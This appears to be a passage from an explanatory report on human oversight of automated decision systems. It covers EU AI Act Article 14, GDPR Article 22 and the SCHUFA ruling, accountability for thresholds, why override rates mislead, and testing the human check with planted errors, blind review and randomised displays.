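### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, the sorting of job applications and credit scoring as examples. Article 14 requires the companies that provide such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

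- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

If the threshold is 0.10, an operator who takes "flagged" to mean "probably positive" fails on the third point. A provider that shows only categories therefore has to explain what each category means.

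These are conditions for oversight, but Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors a person has to catch. A provider could supply training, a warning about automation bias and an override button to someone who still approves every recommendation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance, although an operator who reverses correct recommendations can do just as much harm.

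For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%, but if the second simply agrees with the first, they catch only 60%, even though the file still has two signatures.

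These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* adds that the underlying obligations have not changed.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are non-binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that, under the draft, a system doesn't stop being high-risk just because a person makes the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's reason is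 that human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. A lender therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by having an employee confirm each result.

### When a score counts as the decision

An employee's signature may not be enough under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) either. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, and it must provide safeguards. For decisions that rest on a contract or consent, the safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

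In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies lenders with scores estimating how likely people are to make their payments. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

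The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The bank usually couldn't explain the score. SCHUFA could, but it would not have owed the applicant the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions if only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision.

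By the same reasoning, a "refuse" recommendation from an outside company could count as the decision if staff almost always follow it. Using a category instead of a number would probably make no difference, since the applicant's position is the same. The judgment applies less directly when a lender produces the recommendation itself, because the lender then has the score and also makes the decision. Whether that decision is "solely" automated depends on how much the employee contributes to it.

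The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show how much staff rely on a recommendation. Suppose that staff at two lenders each follow 97% of recommendations to refuse. Without the recommendation, staff at the first lender would have refused 95% of the same applicants, while staff at the second would have refused 60%. The recommendation raised refusals by two percentage points at the first lender and by 37 at the second, so the second lender depends on it much more, even though both have the same rate of agreement.

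The overall rate can also mislead in the other direction. If a system recommends refusing 200 of 2,000 applicants and staff override 60 of its recommendations, they follow 97% of its advice. But all 60 overrides might be refusals of people the system recommended approving. Staff would then have followed every recommendation to refuse, the kind at issue in the SCHUFA case.

### Who answers for the threshold?

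A category makes it easy to see whether the operator departed from the advice. If the system recommends refusal and the loan officer approves, the file records an override, and the organisation can ask her why. If the file contains only a score of 0.61, people can disagree about whether she overrode the system. Categories also let an organisation count how often its staff follow each kind of advice.

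But this record omits how close the case's score was to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.10, and one officer clears a case scored 0.11 while another clears a case scored 0.95. Both files are marked "flag overridden". If both cases turn out badly, an investigator who has only these files can't tell that the first officer accepted an 11% risk and the second a 95% risk.

An operator may also have to answer for a threshold that someone else set. Suppose the costs of false alarms and missed cases justify a threshold of 0.10, but a manager sets it at 0.25 because the office has too few investigators. Among 100 cases scored 0.20, about 20 are positive. The system flags none of the 100, and officers close them under their own names. When one of these cases ends in harm, the file shows the officer's decision and the absence of a flag, but not the manager's choice of threshold.

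Gaube and colleagues warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. They divide oversight into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct single outputs, those in the systemic layer watch for patterns across many cases and can redesign or retrain the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. People in the systemic layer are responsible for dealing with a misplaced threshold, since a loan officer can't be expected to discover it from one file.

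Appointing more people doesn't necessarily make responsibility clearer. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The organisation has to specify which of them can change a decision, which can change the threshold and which must act on a complaint.

An organisation can fill many of the gaps in the record while still showing operators only the category. For each case, the system can store the score, the threshold in force and the name of the person who approved that threshold. Any benefit of coarsening comes from what an operator sees when she decides, so showing an auditor the rest later does not reduce it. But the auditor should judge her by what she knew at the time. If she expects blame for overriding a high score she never saw, she may stop overriding flags altogether.

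### Two offices with the same override rate

Managers often look at how often staff override a system. Two hypothetical benefits offices use the same system on similar cases. Each handles 2,000 recommendations and overrides 60 (3%). An unusually thorough investigation later establishes the correct decision in every case.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 2,000 | 2,000 |
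| Overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff corrected | 48 | 6 |
| Correct recommendations that staff reversed | 12 | 54 |
| Wrong decisions after the human check | 64 | 148 |

The offices' logs contain only the first two rows, which are the same for both offices. Office A catches 48% of the system's errors and makes decisions more accurate. Office B catches 6% and adds so many mistakes of its own that it would do better to accept every recommendation. Its staff would have caught about three errors by choosing 60 cases at random, so their judgment adds almost nothing.

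A lower override rate wouldn't show whether the check is real either. Suppose a third office overrides only ten of its 2,000 recommendations, and all ten overrides are right. The staff caught every error if the system made ten, but missed 90 if it made 100. To interpret the rate, the office needs to know how often the system is wrong, which the log doesn't record.

A target for overrides would make the override rate even less informative. Office B already meets a 3% target, and if the target were 5%, its staff could meet it by reversing another 40 decisions without reading the files. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can instead reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

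People may also accept a recommendation without looking at it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people to oversee an AI system and then design an interface for that task.

Twelve people with grading experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 student answers. Most began by regrading every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating. When they designed a better interface, two of the four groups left out the "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the whole task. This would let overseers concentrate on selected cases, but the interface's log would show only which grades they changed. To find out which grades they had checked, the organisation would also need to record which files they opened.

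The participants also chose different cases to check. One looked at tests with full marks and so could only take points away, while another tried to stop students from failing because of an AI error. Each would miss errors that the other might catch. Faas and colleagues studied how participants experienced the work and did not measure how many errors participants found. Still, these differences suggest that any test of oversight should include errors in both directions.

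### Planted errors and blind reviews

The most direct way to tell Office A from Office B is to give their staff recommendations that the organisation knows are wrong. If each office received 50 of these, mixed in with ordinary work and as hard to spot as real errors, Office A should catch about 24 and Office B about three. The software fault in Allegheny County's child protection tool accidentally created such a test.

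The test also needs correct recommendations on similar cases, because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation would catch all 50 errors. Staff should know that the organisation runs such tests, but not which cases it has planted. The organisation must use invented or already settled cases, or stop the planted decisions before they affect anyone.

Planted errors can easily be too obvious. Staff may notice a recommendation that treats a 30-year-old as a pensioner but miss one based on an outdated income record. If most real errors are like the outdated record, an office could do well on the test and still miss many real errors. The organisation should therefore model its planted errors on mistakes it has found in past cases. It should also plant enough of them to measure the catch rate precisely. With 20 planted errors, the margin of error on Office A's 48% catch rate is about 22 percentage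 points either way, compared with about ten for 100. But planting too many could inflate the catch rate, since people who meet errors more often may look harder.

To find kinds of mistake it has never noticed, which planted errors can't reveal, an organisation can have a second person decide a random sample of unflagged cases afresh. The reviewer shouldn't see the system's output or the first decision, since either could influence her. The organisation should also mix in some flagged cases, or she will know that the system had flagged none of the cases.

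Blind review takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If reviewers find no positive cases in 300 unflagged files, the organisation can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in 892, the rate in the earlier 10,000-case example, they would need to find none in about 2,700 files. They can save time by sampling more heavily from cases just below the threshold, where misses should be more common, and weighting the results to represent all unflagged cases.

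Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer wrongly calls 2% of negative files positive, a review of 1,000 unflagged files will produce about 20 false positives and perhaps one true positive. A second reviewer or new evidence has to confirm each positive before the organisation counts it as a case that both the system and the operator missed.

### Evidence from outcomes and scores

An organisation can also check whether its overrides turned out to be right. In the example, 48 of Office A's 60 overrides were right, compared with six of Office B's 60. The system was wrong in 5% of cases, so overrides chosen at random would be right about 5% of the time, and Office B's 10% is hardly better than that.

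The share of overrides that were correct doesn't account for the errors that staff never corrected. Someone who makes three overrides and is right each time has a perfect record, even if she let 97 other errors through. The organisation therefore has to combine this measure with planted errors or blind review. Outcomes are also missing for some overrides. For example, if staff refuse a loan against the system's advice, the lender can't see whether the applicant would have repaid it.

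Decisions about cases near the threshold provide evidence sooner, because nobody has to wait for outcomes. Suppose officers who see only a category refuse 20% of applicants just on the favourable side of the threshold and 85% of those just past it. As with Kentucky's bail categories, the 65-point jump comes mainly from the category shown. It shows that the officers depend heavily on the category, but not that they are wrong to do so.

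The pattern of overrides can also help show whether staff are checking cases. A calibrated system with a sensibly placed threshold is wrong most often near that threshold, so attentive staff should usually find more reasons to override there. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 cases in each office have scores close to the threshold. Office A makes 40 of its 60 overrides among these cases, a rate of 10%, and overrides 1.25% of the rest. Office B makes 12 overrides near the threshold and 48 elsewhere, a rate of 3% in both groups, which is what random choice would produce.

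This comparison works best when staff can't see the score. Someone who can see it could produce Office A's pattern by reversing borderline cases without reading them. An even pattern doesn't prove inattention, because staff may know about errors unrelated to the score, such as identity mix-ups. The organisation should use the pattern to decide which office to examine first, not to discipline anyone.

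### Varying what operators see

The two lenders with a 97% agreement rate differed in what their staff would have decided without the recommendation. An organisation can measure what its own staff would decide by withholding the recommendation in a random selection of cases, or by showing it only after the operator has recorded her own decision. It can also compare formats, for example by showing some operators a category and others the full score. In live cases, it should compare only displays it would be willing to use anyway, and never show a false recommendation that could affect a real person.

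The result should include each kind of error separately, because a recommendation can change how readily people say "yes" without changing their overall accuracy, as the word-puzzle experiment showed.

The way an organisation randomises the display can change the result. In the Dane County trial, the same judge saw the risk assessment in some cases and not in others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* points out that a judge who sees a tool only half the time may give it less attention than one who always sees it. Suppose the tool disagrees with judges in 30% of cases, always by recommending detention where they would release. Judges who see it in half their cases follow it in 40% of these disagreements, while judges who always see it follow it in 60%. A trial that randomises by case will show that the tool raises detention by 12 percentage points,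 while one that gives it to some judges for every case and to others for none will show an increase of 18 points. Both calculations are correct, but the second better predicts what would happen if every judge always had the tool.

The threshold can also affect the result. The paper used data from Dane County to simulate judges who respond less to a tool as it labels more people high-risk. When the researchers lowered the threshold, the simulated tool recommended detention more often, and its measured effect on decisions shrank. This follows from the rule they gave the simulated judges, so it doesn't show that real judges behave this way. But the rule is plausible, given how people respond to frequent alarms, so an organisation that changes the threshold should test the human check again rather than assume the earlier result still holds.

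The same assumption also reverses the effect of the trial's design. Judges who see the tool in every case see twice as many high-risk labels as those who see it in half, so they respond to it less. A trial that randomises by case would then overestimate the effect of full use. An organisation could find out which assumption fits its staff by showing the tool to some people in every case, to some in none and to others in half their cases. Each group would need enough people to average out differences in skill, and a small office won't have that many.

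### Finding the cause of a failure

Office B's results don't show that its staff are careless. Gaube and colleagues list conditions that people need to monitor and intervene effectively, and an organisation can check these in turn. The operator needs to have evidence of an error available, notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is practical in the time she has.

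Each failure calls for a different remedy, and more reminders about automation bias would help with none of them. If the correct income was in a database that Office B's staff couldn't open, the organisation should give them access. If they opened it and misread the figures, training may help. If they recognised the error but needed approval from a supervisor who was never available, the organisation has to change the approval procedure.

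Time is often the easiest condition to check. Faas and colleagues' participants had less than 15 seconds per answer if they wanted to read them all, so their first approach could not have worked. An office can calculate the time available per case by dividing the hours it allows for review by the number of recommendations its staff must approve. If a proper check takes ten minutes and staff have two minutes per case, they can properly check at most one case in five, and the office should decide which cases to check instead of recording all five as reviewed.

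An office that passes should still repeat the tests. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI may gradually lose the expertise they need to oversee it. Office A's staff may catch 48% of errors because they spent years deciding such cases themselves. Successors who have only ever confirmed recommendations may catch far fewer.
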